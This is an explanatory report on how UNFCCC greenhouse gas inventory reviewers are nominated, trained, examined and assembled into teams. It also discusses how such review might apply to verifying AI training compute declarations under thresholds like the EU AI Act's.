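# Reviewer rosters, training and confidentiality rules in UNFCCC inventory review, and their use for reviewing AI training compute

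## What inventory review is, and why it is compared with checking AI training compute

Inventory review is the checking of national greenhouse gas accounts, called inventories, by experts from other countries. It takes place under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 climate treaty, and two later agreements that build on it, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Each Party (a state that has joined the relevant treaty, or the European Union) compiles its own inventory and sends it to the secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff in Bonn. A review team then examines the figures and the methods behind them and writes a public report. Annual review has been mandatory since 2003 for the Annex I Parties, the mostly industrialised countries listed in the Convention's first annex.

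No international body does anything comparable for artificial intelligence. The European Union and California attach legal duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but only the developers know for certain how much they used. States that wanted to hold each other to limits on AI training would face a problem that climate negotiators have faced for decades. The side under review calculates the number itself, partly from records it would rather keep private, and its rivals have to believe the result.

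### What an inventory contains

An inventory lists a country's greenhouse gas emissions, and the amounts removed by forests and soils, by source, gas and year. Parties to the Paris Agreement adopted the current rules for what it must contain at Katowice in 2018. Under those rules, published in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties*, each Party reports on energy, industry, agriculture, land use and forestry, and waste. The inventory covers seven gases and every year from 1990 to a final year no more than two years before submission. Developing countries that need flexibility may report fewer gases and fewer years.

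Little of this comes from a meter on a chimney. Compilers mostly multiply a quantity of activity by an emission factor, the gas released per unit of that activity:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Compilers multiply the tonnes of coal burnt by the carbon dioxide emitted per tonne to get one entry in the tables. They then convert the other gases into carbon dioxide equivalent, counting a tonne of methane as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

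The methods come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, but leave Parties some choices. A Party may use a national method if it explains why. It may also skip a source that emits less than 0.05 per cent of the national total or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. When its methods change, it must recalculate earlier years.

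Any of those choices can change the total, which is the main reason other governments want someone other than the reporting country to check it. A country often states its target as a cut from an earlier year's emissions. Overstating emissions for that earlier year makes the target easier to meet, and so does leaving a source out of the latest year's figure. Countries that have paid for real reductions do not want others to claim the same reductions without making them. The treaty's governing conference also uses the reviews. UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention* state that one aim of review is to give the conference accurate and consistent information for judging how Parties are carrying out the Convention.

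### One review, from submission to published report

Parties to the Paris Agreement must submit biennial transparency reports, which include the inventory. Under the Katowice rules, the secretariat starts preparing for the review as soon as a Party submits its report. It agrees the dates of the review week with the Party at least 14 weeks ahead. At least ten weeks ahead, it assembles a team from the roster of experts, a list of people nominated by governments and intergovernmental organisations. Two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, direct the team, and a review officer from the secretariat coordinates the work.

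Reviewers, coordinated by the lead reviewers, should send their first questions at least four weeks before the review week, and they can ask for more information before and during that week. The Party answers within two weeks if it can. *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), a workshop presentation from Bangkok, reports that replies take a lot of time, that reviewers find many small inconsistencies, and that a Party cannot act on some of the recommendations because it lacks data or resources.

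At the end of the week the team gives the Party a draft list of improvements. A "recommendation" concerns something the Party was obliged to do (a "shall" in the rules), while an "encouragement" concerns something that wasn't mandatory. The team then has two months to write a draft report, the Party has one month to comment (or three, for a developing country that needs the flexibility), and the team has another month to finish. The reviewers are collectively responsible for the findings. The secretariat compiles and edits the text under the lead reviewers' guidance, and the report is published on the UNFCCC website, in principle within 12 months of the start of the process.

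### Four formats, and what reviewers see in each

How much of a Party's records the reviewers see depends a good deal on where they sit.

In a simplified review, the secretariat does the initial check without a review team. Its staff check the inventory for completeness and consistency with the rules, send the Party a draft within six weeks, and publish the result after the Party has had a chance to comment. Simplified reviews take place in years when a Party must submit an inventory but not a biennial transparency report, and the next year's review team follows up on the findings.

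In a desk review, the experts work from their own countries and see the submission and anything the Party sends in reply to questions. Parties agreed to reserve this format for routine occasions. A Party should not have a desk review more than once in five years, or for the report that follows a new or updated climate pledge, or for the report that shows whether it met the pledge.

In a centralised review, the team meets in one place and may review several Parties' inventories at once. UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2013) describes one year's reviews of 44 Annex I inventories. Eight centralised reviews in Bonn covered 32 of them, an average of four each. Reviewers visited eleven other Parties, and Malta had a desk review. The reviewers in Bonn can discuss points with each other in person, but they still depend on what the Party sends them.

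Reviewers travel to the Party and meet the people who compiled the figures only in an in-country review. The difference is clearest with confidential data, which has a separate code of practice. The UNFCCC secretariat noted in 2013 that Parties often show such data to visiting reviewers, because at home they can follow their own procedures for sharing it. When a Party withholds it in a centralised review, the team finds the category very hard to check. However, a visit needs the Party's consent. Under the Paris rules, a Party must host one for its first biennial transparency report and for at least two reports in any ten years, but developing countries that need flexibility may choose a centralised review instead.

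### Three legal settings

Reviewers do much the same technical work under all three treaties. What can happen to a Party afterwards varies a great deal.

Reviews under the Convention have very few consequences. Reviewers of Annex I Parties must work in a "facilitative, non-confrontational" manner and refrain from political judgement, and they cannot impose penalties. They identify problems, the next team gives priority to any that remain, and the Conference of the Parties receives the information.

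Article 8 of the Kyoto Protocol gave reviewers more power over industrialised countries with binding emission targets. A team that found an estimate faulty could calculate a replacement, called an adjustment, and recommend it. The UNFCCC rules of procedure cover cases where a country disputes an adjustment. Under the UNFCCC procedures, the Protocol's Compliance Committee had a facilitative branch to help Parties and an enforcement branch. The enforcement branch dealt with emission targets, methods and reporting, and Parties' eligibility for the Protocol's trading mechanisms (UNFCCC, 2017). It considered two cases in 2007 and 2008, according to the UNFCCC committee's annual report. The cases concerned Greece and Canada, according to the UNFCCC contents list for the French edition. The branch suspended Greece from the trading mechanisms for part of 2008 because a review team had found weaknesses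 in how the country compiled its inventory.

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement extended review to all Parties and removed the penalties. Review teams must work in a "non-intrusive, non-punitive" manner and may not judge whether a Party's climate target is adequate. After the review report is published, other governments can send the Party written questions online and then question it in an open session. A 12-member committee may examine significant and persistent inconsistencies in a Party's reports, but only with that Party's consent, and it cannot impose sanctions.

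By that modest standard, the first round has gone fairly well. *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an October 2026 brief from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, counts 138 Parties that have reported and describes the reviews as constructive. Its main criticism is that governments and civil society paid far less attention to the public stage than planned. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026.

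Anyone using this history as a model has to choose between the Kyoto Protocol, whose reviews could lead to penalties but covered only a few dozen countries, and the Paris Agreement, whose reviews carry no penalties and cover nearly all countries. This difference doesn't by itself show that penalties drive states away, since the two treaties differ in many other ways, but nobody has yet run the stricter kind of review on a global scale.

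### Training compute, thresholds and logs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A developer can work it out from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a 16-bit number format, would perform roughly 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations if it ran at 40 per cent of peak for 100 days. Like an inventory entry, this calculation multiplies an activity by some factors, and it has a similar weakness because somebody has to choose the factors. The same chip performs about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format, so a developer that switched formats and kept the same share of peak would roughly double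 its count with the same chips and training time. A declaration that did not state the number format would be hard to compare with others.

A compute threshold is a level of training compute at which a legal duty begins. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the EU AI Act classes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as general-purpose AI with systemic risk and places extra obligations on its provider. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in effect since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. That threshold may change. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, called 10²⁶ a starting point, and the company has argued for 10²⁵ since June 2026.

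Training compute works best as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, first through notification and then through tests of the model itself. It would leave decisions about safeguards to those later steps. The caseload could still be heavy, since Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028.

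A training log is the record a developer's systems keep of a training run, including the hardware, time, throughput, settings and results. It is the closest equivalent in AI to the fuel statistics behind an inventory. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a broader record: a company database of every workload, with the type of work, the chips, the model and data involved, and the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). A reviewer would still have to convert GPU-hours into operations using the formula above. They also argue that the basic version of their proposal would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat.

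### How far off an outside estimate can be

Outsiders estimate training compute without logs, working back from things like prices and chip supplies. In December 2026 they had a rare chance to check their estimates against a developer's disclosure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. The article is mostly about another measure, pretraining loss (roughly, how well a raw model predicts text), but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with the compute figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, says the count includes the later stages of training as well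 as the first.

In a comment under that post, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, revised his estimate of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 series of Claude models. He now thought that several of them probably used less than 10²⁶, and he attributed the difference to some combination of number format, chip utilisation and the amount of training text per parameter. A training log would quickly show the number format and the amount of text per parameter. The error matters because correcting it moves those models from above California's threshold to below it. Forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold may well be too high for the same reason.

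This is one company's disclosure, and estimates for other developers may be closer. Kaplan's figure is also Anthropic's claim about its own models. Outsiders can adjust their estimates to fit it but cannot confirm it without the records.

The same disclosure raises a more basic doubt about whether compute is the right thing to check. backslashN argued that if strong models need less compute than people thought, agreements that rely on watching large computing clusters could miss dangerous work on smaller ones. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which is still unknown. McCandlish concluded more narrowly that regulators should also look at what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. If states ever set up a compute-review body, its figures could be perfectly accurate but might no longer indicate how much danger there is.

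### Where the comparison breaks down

An inventory covers a whole economy, and most of it is public. An outsider can estimate a country's energy emissions reasonably well from national fuel statistics and the IPCC's standard factors without anyone's permission, so secrecy is a problem only in particular categories. Training logs belong to a few firms, which usually keep even their total training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 reported. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessors have, but this plan is voluntary and covers only one firm. Reviewers working for a treaty body would have almost nothing to examine until a company or its government gave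 them access.

The other difference is that a training log could be worth far more to a military rival than emissions data. Climate negotiators let Parties merge categories in their tables to protect defence secrets, but a rival would gain only so much from learning how much fuel an army burns. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in AI capability to better algorithms, and a skilled reader may be able to infer some of those algorithms from the settings and results in a log. A government that regards its AI developers as a strategic asset might therefore refuse to show foreign experts any of its training runs, even if it lets them review its emissions inventory every year.

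## How a person becomes a certified reviewer

Everyone who reviews a country's report under the Paris Agreement has obtained the approval of a government or an intergovernmental organisation and then passed at least one exam. Anyone may read the course materials, but only people on the roster of experts may sit the exams.

### From application to first invitation

According to UNFCCC's *Roster of Experts*, a new expert starts by asking the secretariat for access to an online portal, then fills in a profile and submits it. The secretariat does not process incomplete profiles.

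The application then goes to the national focal point, the government's official contact with the secretariat, or to a roster custodian the government has appointed. Either can approve or reject it. An expert nominated by an intergovernmental organisation needs approval from that organisation's contact point instead. Governments share no common standard for this decision. According to UNFCCC's *Questions related to the Training programme for BTR technical expert review* (2025), the wait depends on the focal point's own criteria. The published steps include no deadline and no appeal, so a focal point can block an application by not answering it.

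Approval may also cover only some kinds of review. UNFCCC's *Overview of the existing training programmes for technical expert reviews* (2019) gives the example of an expert whose government nominated them to analyse developing countries' reports but not to review inventories. That person might never be invited to the inventory course.

Nobody can stop a candidate at the next step, because the courses are free and open to all. There are five:

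- Course A is an overview of the review process, and every reviewer must pass its exam.
- Course B covers inventories. B1 deals with general guidance, and B2 to B6 deal with the separate sectors.
- Course C covers progress towards a country's climate pledge, including its policies and its emission projections.
- Course D covers finance, technology and other support that a country gives to developing countries.
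- Course E covers climate impacts and adaptation, which reviewers examine only if the Party asks.

A new inventory reviewer must therefore pass at least three exams: Course A, Course B1 and one sector course. An experienced reviewer may need only Course A, because UNFCCC's *Training programmes for expert reviewers* exempts people from the Course B exams if they passed the older inventory exams and took part in a review. Someone who passed the older exams but never took part in a review has to take the new ones.

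The exams are online and in English. Candidates choose a time within a two-week window and agree to an honour code. They have between 70 and 135 minutes for each exam, plus 20 if they asked in advance for extra time because of language. The questions are multiple-choice, true-or-false and matching, and candidates may consult the reporting rules and the IPCC guidelines. Software marks the answers immediately, and the pass mark is 65 out of 100. Candidates who fail can try again in a retake period a few days later, with a limit of three attempts at each exam per calendar year. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, a US non-profit that trains emissions accountants, hosts the exam platform.

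At this step, only the exam score and some administrative limits can stop a candidate. UNFCCC's *BTR Reviewers Training Programme* (2026), a registration notice, advises experts to take no more than three exams per period and allows three unexplained absences a year. These limits are probably meant to save staff time. UNFCCC found that in 2018 experts registered for 2,003 exams in the programme for developing countries' reports but took only about 670. Staff had to process every registration.

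Experts who pass receive a certificate with no expiry date. They are then eligible to serve, but the secretariat decides whom to invite when it puts teams together. Experts can decline an invitation, and in practice they may be unable to accept one if their employer won't release them or their government won't pay.

### Training rules since 2003

The exam requirement goes back to decision 12/CP.9, UNFCCC's *Issues relating to the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories*, which the Conference of the Parties adopted in 2003. It required anyone who had taken part in fewer than two reviews before 2004 to pass a basic course before joining a team. More experienced people were exempt, as many still are. The basic course covered the review guidelines and most inventory sectors. There were separate courses on land use and forestry, on teamwork, and on handling confidential information.

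Candidates generally took the basic exam at a final seminar, supervised by secretariat staff. They could retake it once if they had done their coursework on time and the retake cost the secretariat nothing. Places on instructor-led courses went first to inventory experts from countries that had not yet taken part in reviews.

Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol needed a second set of courses because they could replace a country's figures. From 2006 the secretariat offered online courses on national inventory systems, adjustments, and accounting for each country's emission allowance. In 2009 it added courses on national registries and the Protocol's land-use rules. Only people who had passed the basic course could take the Kyoto Protocol courses, and which exams they had to pass depended on their role in the review team.

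This matching of exams to roles didn't entirely work. Experienced experts who wanted to lead a Kyoto review had to pass the land-use exam even if they specialised in another field, such as energy, and many found it hard. Lead reviewers objected that they would never take over the land-use specialist's job. By 2019 the UNFCCC had acknowledged that reviewers were not fully observing the rules on which exams each of them had to pass.

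Parties revised the inventory training in 2014, partly to cope with a shortage of reviewers. IISD's summary of the draft (2014) listed more consistent reviews and less time per task among the aims. The new courses were on average twice as long as the old ones, because they had to cover newer IPCC methods and included more case studies. New reviewers sat two exams in person, a two-hour closed-book exam on the overview and a three-hour exam on their sector. The sector exam became open-book in 2019.

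Like its predecessor, the Paris programme combines one general course with one or more specialised courses. The 2018 Katowice rules required experts to complete training before serving, and Parties adopted the programme's design in 2021. The secretariat opened Course A in March 2023, Courses B to D that September and Course E in December 2024.

The biggest change was replacing the supervised, in-person inventory exam with an online one that software can mark. The secretariat had already dropped written answers from the main exams for reviewers of developing countries' reports because it lacked the resources to mark them. In its 2019 overview, the secretariat warned that people sitting exams online might copy or photograph the questions, since staff could write only a few versions. An honour code is fairly weak protection against that, though cheating matters less when candidates are allowed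 to look things up.

Online exams fixed a serious unfairness in the old retake rule. Experts from developed countries who failed could usually try again when a review team visited their country, or on a trip to Bonn. Developing countries had no such inventory visits, and the secretariat could not spend money on arranging retakes. Most experts from developing countries gave up after failing once.

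### Candidates, passes and failures

The published figures are incomplete and measure different things in different years. UNFCCC's annual reports for 2011 and 2013 give numbers of people, while its *Sixth and last progress update on the development of the training programme* (2025) gives the Paris figures as average pass rates.

| Year | Programme | Candidates | Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
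| 2010 | Kyoto courses | 194 | 144 | 50 |
| 2011 | Kyoto courses | 68 | 65 | 3 |
| 2012 | Kyoto courses | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| 2013 | Kyoto courses | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| 2011 | Basic inventory course, first round | 22 at the final seminar | 18 | 4 |
| 2013 | Basic inventory course, first round | 34 sat the exams | 19 | 15 |
| 2023 | Paris, Course A only | over 1,100 registered | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | Paris, Courses A to D | over 4,200 registered | 78.8% | 21.2% |
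| 2025, to May | Paris, all courses | over 900 registered | 76.6% | 23.4% |

The Kyoto rows count candidates as passing if they passed at least one exam, so those figures make the results look better than they were. The rows for the basic course also leave out people who dropped out early. In total, 27 experts began the 2011 round and 39 began the 2013 round.

The Paris pass rate fell after 2023, probably because candidates could take only the general overview that year. The 2024 figure of 4,200 most likely counts registrations for separate exams. UNFCCC describes it as a number of experts, but only 1,554 people had passed the compulsory Course A by May 2025.

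The number of qualified people has grown. UNFCCC's *Training programme of experts for review under the Paris Agreement* (2024) reports 1,082 passes in Course A by April 2024, and the total rose by about 470 over the next year. Passes in B1, the general inventory course, rose from 227 to 611 over the same period. By May 2025, 655 people (371 new experts and 284 experienced ones) were eligible to review inventories. About 200 other new experts had passed A and B1 but were not yet eligible, presumably because they still needed to pass a sector exam.

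Experts from developing countries have had a harder time qualifying as reviewers. By August 2019, 773 people had taken the basic inventory course, 401 from Annex I Parties and 372 from the rest of the world. Of the 414 people then eligible to review, 244 came from Annex I Parties and 170 from elsewhere. Experts from outside Annex I made up 48 per cent of those who had taken the course but only 41 per cent of those eligible.

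Average exam scores show the same gap. These are for the inventory module in the programme for reviewers of developing countries' reports, which had the same pass mark of 65:

| Year | Experts from Annex I Parties | Experts from other Parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
| 2016 | 73.8 | 68.3 |
| 2017 | 66.3 | 53.0 |
| 2018 | 55.8 | 50.6 |
| 2019 | 69.1 | 61.4 |

The most likely reason is experience. The UNFCCC noted in 2013 that experts from developing countries usually don't work on inventories every day. Many Annex I candidates help compile an inventory every year, and some governments use the course to train new inventory staff.

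Scores also fell for both groups between 2016 and 2018. UNFCCC attributed this to more newcomers, after two years in which many candidates were experienced reviewers. It saw a similar pattern in the basic inventory course, whose early candidates included many people who had helped write the IPCC guidelines. Later candidates had less background and longer courses, usually on top of a full-time job. A falling pass rate can therefore be a sign that the programme is reaching the people it needs, though that doesn't help much if they then fail and leave.

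The 2025 update gives only overall pass rates for the Paris exams, so it is unclear whether online retakes have narrowed the gap. They probably help, since counting retakes raised pass rates by 4 to 20 per cent in the programme for developing countries' reports, which had a built-in retake period.

### What a pass certifies

Someone who passes has shown that they know the reporting rules, the review procedure and the IPCC methods for at least one sector, or can find them quickly. This knowledge matters because a reviewer who doesn't know which requirements are mandatory will make recommendations where the rules allow only encouragements, and different teams will treat similar countries differently.

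A live review also takes judgement. The reviewer has to notice which small oddities could change a country's total, ask about them in a way the Party can answer, and agree on a finding with colleagues by the end of the week. Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019) observed in *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* that reviewers often think their job is to find every problem, however small. Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a reviewer still thinks this way.

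The best evidence of a gap between passing the exams and being ready to review comes from a related programme, which trains reviewers of developed countries' biennial reports. Candidates' average scores were above the pass mark in every course. Yet in 2019 the UNFCCC recorded comments from lead reviewers and secretariat staff about new reviewers who needed a lot of guidance on applying the rules and drafting findings, and who sometimes became a burden on the whole team. These are the impressions of people who ran the reviews, and nobody seems to have compared exam scores with later performance. Still, those people had no obvious reason to criticise their own training programme.

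In May 2026, lead reviewers made much the same point about the Paris reviews. In UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), they called for "practical hands-on training to bridge the gap" between the courses and real reviews. They also asked the secretariat to look for ways to include more new experts in teams and give them more technical support. Even so, they praised the secretariat's training work and said that the reviews had greatly improved.

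The older inventory programme included a three-day seminar with a mock centralised review, in which trainees worked on real inventories, wrote questions to the Party and drafted parts of a report alongside experienced reviewers. Around 30 people took part in each round, and the secretariat paid the travel costs of participants from developing countries. A seminar like this costs far more per person than an online exam.

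The Paris programme offers courses with instructors and hands-on sessions only when money is available. The secretariat held two such sessions at the Bonn climate talks in June 2025, each 90 minutes long, and neither was about inventories. Reviewers of international carbon trading, however, can attend a training session with an instructor every year, according to UNFCCC's *Article 6 Technical Expert Review*.

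New reviewers can also learn on the job. Under the 2003 decision, they were to do their first review alongside experienced colleagues, and in 2013 the secretariat tried to add a fourth energy expert to each centralised review to make room for newcomers. But most of the 34 new experts who served that year took full responsibility as reviewers straight away. There are so few experts to choose from that a team can rarely include someone who is only there to learn.

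A mock review looks like the cheaper way to close the gap, and much of the material for one is already public. Trainers could give candidates an old inventory and compare their findings with the report that the real team published. Someone would still have to read the candidates' answers, which is work that the secretariat has been trying to avoid.

### Nomination by governments or open application

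Most of this system tests what candidates know, but a government can keep out a competent person, for any reason or none, by withholding its focal point's approval.

The power to choose candidates gives governments control over which of their citizens, many of them civil servants, spend weeks checking other countries' figures. It also gives them some assurance about everybody else's reviewers, since another government or an intergovernmental organisation has vouched for each of them. That may make an unwelcome finding harder to dismiss as the work of activists, though this is an argument rather than a documented effect. The argument is weakened by the fact that a government that chooses all its own candidates can choose loyal ones, even though reviewers are supposed to serve in a personal capacity.

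Hanle and colleagues acknowledge that government approval also has a practical purpose, because it can show that the government is willing to support the expert. The government often has to pay for travel and give the expert time off from other work. An approval that committed the government to both would be very useful to the secretariat.

The UNFCCC roster held 770 inventory experts in 2011, but only 288 of them were eligible to review. In 2013 the secretariat wrote to almost everyone nominated since mid-2011, and many never replied or had contact details that no longer worked. Only a few governments regularly removed people who had retired or changed jobs. The new portal may not help much yet, because experts already on the roster can't update their own details or fields of expertise and have to email the secretariat about urgent changes.

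Hanle and colleagues, who include a former secretariat official and several veteran reviewers, argued in 2019 that requiring the focal point's approval shut out good candidates and added "bureaucratic and political friction" to technical work. The Paris rules already let intergovernmental organisations nominate experts. Hanle and colleagues proposed using this provision to let individuals and recognised observer organisations also put names forward, under procedures that the intergovernmental organisations would set up. Governments would keep their right to nominate.

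Every nominee would then go through the same screening. They would show suitable technical qualifications, then complete the training and pass the exams, and finally sign an agreement to take part in a minimum number of reviews over a set period. Based on the evidence, I think the agreement is the most useful part of the proposal and a better filter than another exam, because it deals directly with people who qualify and then never serve.

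The paper also proposed a formal certification with three levels, which the public roster would show:

| Level | What the expert has done |
|---|---|
| Reviewer-in-training | Passed the exams but not yet completed a review; works beside an experienced expert |
| Reviewer in good standing | Completed a review satisfactorily; keeps the status by serving regularly and earning high ratings from peers |
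| Lead reviewer | Led a team and passed any training required for that role |

This would fill the gap that the exams leave, because a person would have to perform well in a real review before gaining full status. However, a reviewer who presses an awkward point against the rest of the team may get a poor peer rating even if they are right.

Two of the paper's authors worked for the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, which published the paper and now hosts the exams. The institute trains emissions accountants, so it would benefit from a larger market for training. That is a reason to check the paper's argument, some parts of which are stronger than others.

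The claim that the focal point is a major bottleneck is weaker. By the paper's own count, the roster had 1,147 inventory experts in October 2017, but only 519 had passed all the exams they needed, so governments had put many people on the roster who had not gone on to qualify. The paper also describes well-qualified experts who stopped reviewing after they left government, but mostly because nobody would cover their costs, which open application would not change. However, roster figures don't show how many good candidates a focal point turned down or ignored, or how many never applied.

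Practice has since moved a little towards the proposal. In 2019 the secretariat invited focal points to nominate people, whereas today experts apply and their governments approve or reject the applications. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Experts gear up for new wave of climate reports under Paris Agreement* reported that lead reviewers had also concluded that updated approval processes, outreach and training were urgently needed. But governments can still veto applicants, and the training rules still divide people only into "new" and "experienced", mainly to decide who can skip an exam.

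Leaving nomination with governments is therefore most justified where they pay for their experts and where the reviewed country might otherwise reject the team. These reasons do much less to justify unexplained refusals and inactive roster entries. Parties could address both problems and keep the veto by setting a deadline for focal points to answer, asking them to give reasons when they refuse, and removing entries that neither the expert nor the government renews every few years.

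## How review teams are composed and led, and how balanced they are

The secretariat chooses which qualified experts review each report. The Party under review cannot formally veto individual experts, so its trust in the team depends heavily on the rules that limit the secretariat's choice. The Convention's rules are in decision 13/CP.20, published in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twentieth session* (2015). The Kyoto Protocol's rules are in decision 22/CMP.1, and the Paris Agreement's are in decision 18/CMA.1.

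### The selection rules

The three versions cover much the same ground. The numbers in this table are paragraph numbers in the annex to each decision.

| Subject | Convention | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills that match the report | 29, 36 | 24, 31 | 175, 176 |
| No nationals of the Party under review | 30 | 25 | No such rule |
| Balance between the two country groups | 37 | 32 | 178 |
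| Geographical balance | 37 | 32 | 178 |
| Gender balance | No such rule | No such rule | 178 |
| A speaker of the Party's language | 39 | 34 | 177 |
| Two lead reviewers, one from each group | 38 | 33 | 181 |
| A different team for the next review | 24 | 20 | 179 |
| Service in a personal capacity | 27 | 23 | 167 |

The two country groups are Annex I and non-Annex I Parties under the Convention and the Kyoto Protocol, and developed and developing countries under the Paris Agreement.

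Skills take priority over balance when the secretariat chooses a review team. Under Paris rule 176, a team must include experts for each significant inventory sector and, where relevant, people who can review climate policies, support for developing countries and carbon trading between countries. Under the Convention and Kyoto rules, the secretariat also may not sacrifice skills for balance. The Paris rules don't repeat this, but rule 176 is an obligation, so the secretariat can hardly leave out an energy expert to get a better mix of regions.

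The rules also differ in strength. A Paris team "shall" have one lead reviewer from each country group, but the secretariat has to ensure geographical and gender balance and include a speaker of the local language only "to the extent possible". When few people are available, the secretariat can form a team without the language speaker but not without the second lead reviewer.

The biggest difference is that Convention rule 30 and Kyoto rule 25 exclude nationals of the Party under review and anyone whom that Party nominated or paid, while the Paris rules on team composition contain no such ban. Instead, each reviewer signs a service agreement and declares any potential conflict of interest. UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025) defines a conflict as a personal interest that interferes with the reviewer's duties or impartiality, and gives the example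 of someone who works on preparing, reviewing or submitting the report in question.

A citizen who had nothing to do with their country's report would not clearly fall under that definition. The secretariat can still leave such a person off the team, and very likely would. But other governments used to have a rule they could cite, and now they have to rely on the secretariat's good practice and the expert's own declaration.

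The rotation rule is also weaker than it looks. Under the Convention and Kyoto rules, a team with "identical composition" may not review the same Party twice in a row. Read literally, this allows the secretariat to replace one member and send everyone else back. Under the Kyoto Protocol, decision 24/CMP.1 closed part of this gap by barring the same lead reviewers from handling a Party's inventory in two successive years. Kyoto rule 151 was stricter. When a country wanted to end a suspension from emissions trading, the secretariat had to assemble a new team for that decision, so that the reviewers whose findings had led to the suspension would not be judging their own work.

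### Filling a team from ten experts

To see how the rules interact, suppose the secretariat has to review the inventory of a Portuguese-speaking developing country in Africa, and only ten qualified experts are free that week. Five of the ten come from developing countries, and five of the ten are women.

| Expert | Nominated by | Sector | Reviews done | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The country under review | Land use | 4 | Woman, speaks Portuguese |
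| Bruno | Developing country, Latin America | Energy | 5 | Man, speaks Portuguese, helped compile the inventory under review |
| Chen | Developing country, Asia | Energy | 0 | Man |
| Dora | Developed country, Europe | Energy | 3 | Woman |
| Erik | Developed country, Europe | Industry | 6 | Man |
| Fatima | Developing country, Africa | Agriculture | 0 | Woman |
| Greta | Developed country, Europe | Agriculture | 2 | Woman |
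| Hugo | Developed country, Europe | Land use | 4 | Man, speaks Portuguese |
| Isaac | Developing country, Africa | Waste | 0 | Man |
| Julia | Developed country, North America | Waste | 2 | Woman |

The team needs one expert for each of the five sectors. To keep the numbers small, two of the five will also serve as lead reviewers, and nobody will review the country's climate policies. The secretariat then works through the rules:

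1. **Nationality (Convention 30).** Ana drops out because the country under review nominated her. Hugo is now the only land-use expert.
2. **Conflict of interest (service agreement).** Bruno declares that he helped compile the inventory, so the secretariat moves him to another team. Chen and Dora remain for energy.
3. **Skills (Paris 176).** Erik is the only industry expert and Hugo the only land-use expert, so both are on the team.
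4. **Lead reviewers (Paris 180 and 181).** Erik, with six reviews behind him, can lead for the developed countries. Chen, Fatima and Isaac are the only candidates left from developing countries, and none of them has ever taken part in a review. Rule 180 asks for "every effort" to find lead reviewers with experience, and on the developing-country side there is nobody.
5. **Balance (Paris 178).** Chen takes energy and Fatima takes agriculture. If Isaac took waste, developing countries would have three of the five places but the team would have only one woman. The secretariat picks Julia. The team now has three men and two women, from four regions.
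6. **Language (Paris 177).** Hugo speaks Portuguese.

Experienced lead reviewers from developing countries run out first, even though half of the original pool came from those countries. The secretariat can waive the preference for experience but not the requirement for a developing-country lead. It would have to look outside the pool of ten or appoint Chen or Fatima as lead, though neither has ever taken part in a review.

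The example also shows why counting nationalities is a poor way to judge whether the secretariat can build good teams. Ana and Bruno were the two most experienced developing-country experts, but both had ties to the country under review. This may be fairly common in practice, since a government is likely to hire people who know its country's language and emissions. The numbers here are made up, however, so they are not evidence of how often the secretariat has this problem.

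### What lead reviewers do and how they are chosen

Lead reviewers are responsible for how the review is done. Under Paris rule 184, they should ensure its quality, objectivity and timeliness, its continuity with earlier reviews, and its consistency across Parties.

In their day-to-day work under rule 185, lead reviewers pass information to the team and monitor its progress. They coordinate the team's questions to the Party and check that the report includes the answers. They also give the other reviewers technical advice and make sure that the team looks first at problems raised in earlier reviews.

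Keeping reviews consistent is the hardest of these duties, because a lead reviewer sees only a few of the teams at work in any year. If one team accepts a gap and another makes a formal recommendation about the same gap in a different country, the second country can fairly complain, even if both teams were careful. The two lead reviewers on one team can't prevent this alone.

The Kyoto Protocol had detailed criteria for choosing lead reviewers, which UNFCCC published with decision 24/CMP.1. Candidates needed extensive experience of preparing inventories or of managing the national arrangements for them. They also needed:

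- at least two earlier reviews, including one in the country under review;
- a strong general understanding of how a whole inventory comes together;
- enough English to communicate with the team and the Party;
- passes in the required exams, and training in handling confidential information and in building consensus.

Management experience was desirable but not compulsory for lead reviewers. They served for two to three years, and the first group had staggered terms so that they wouldn't all leave at once. Only governments could nominate them, not intergovernmental organisations.

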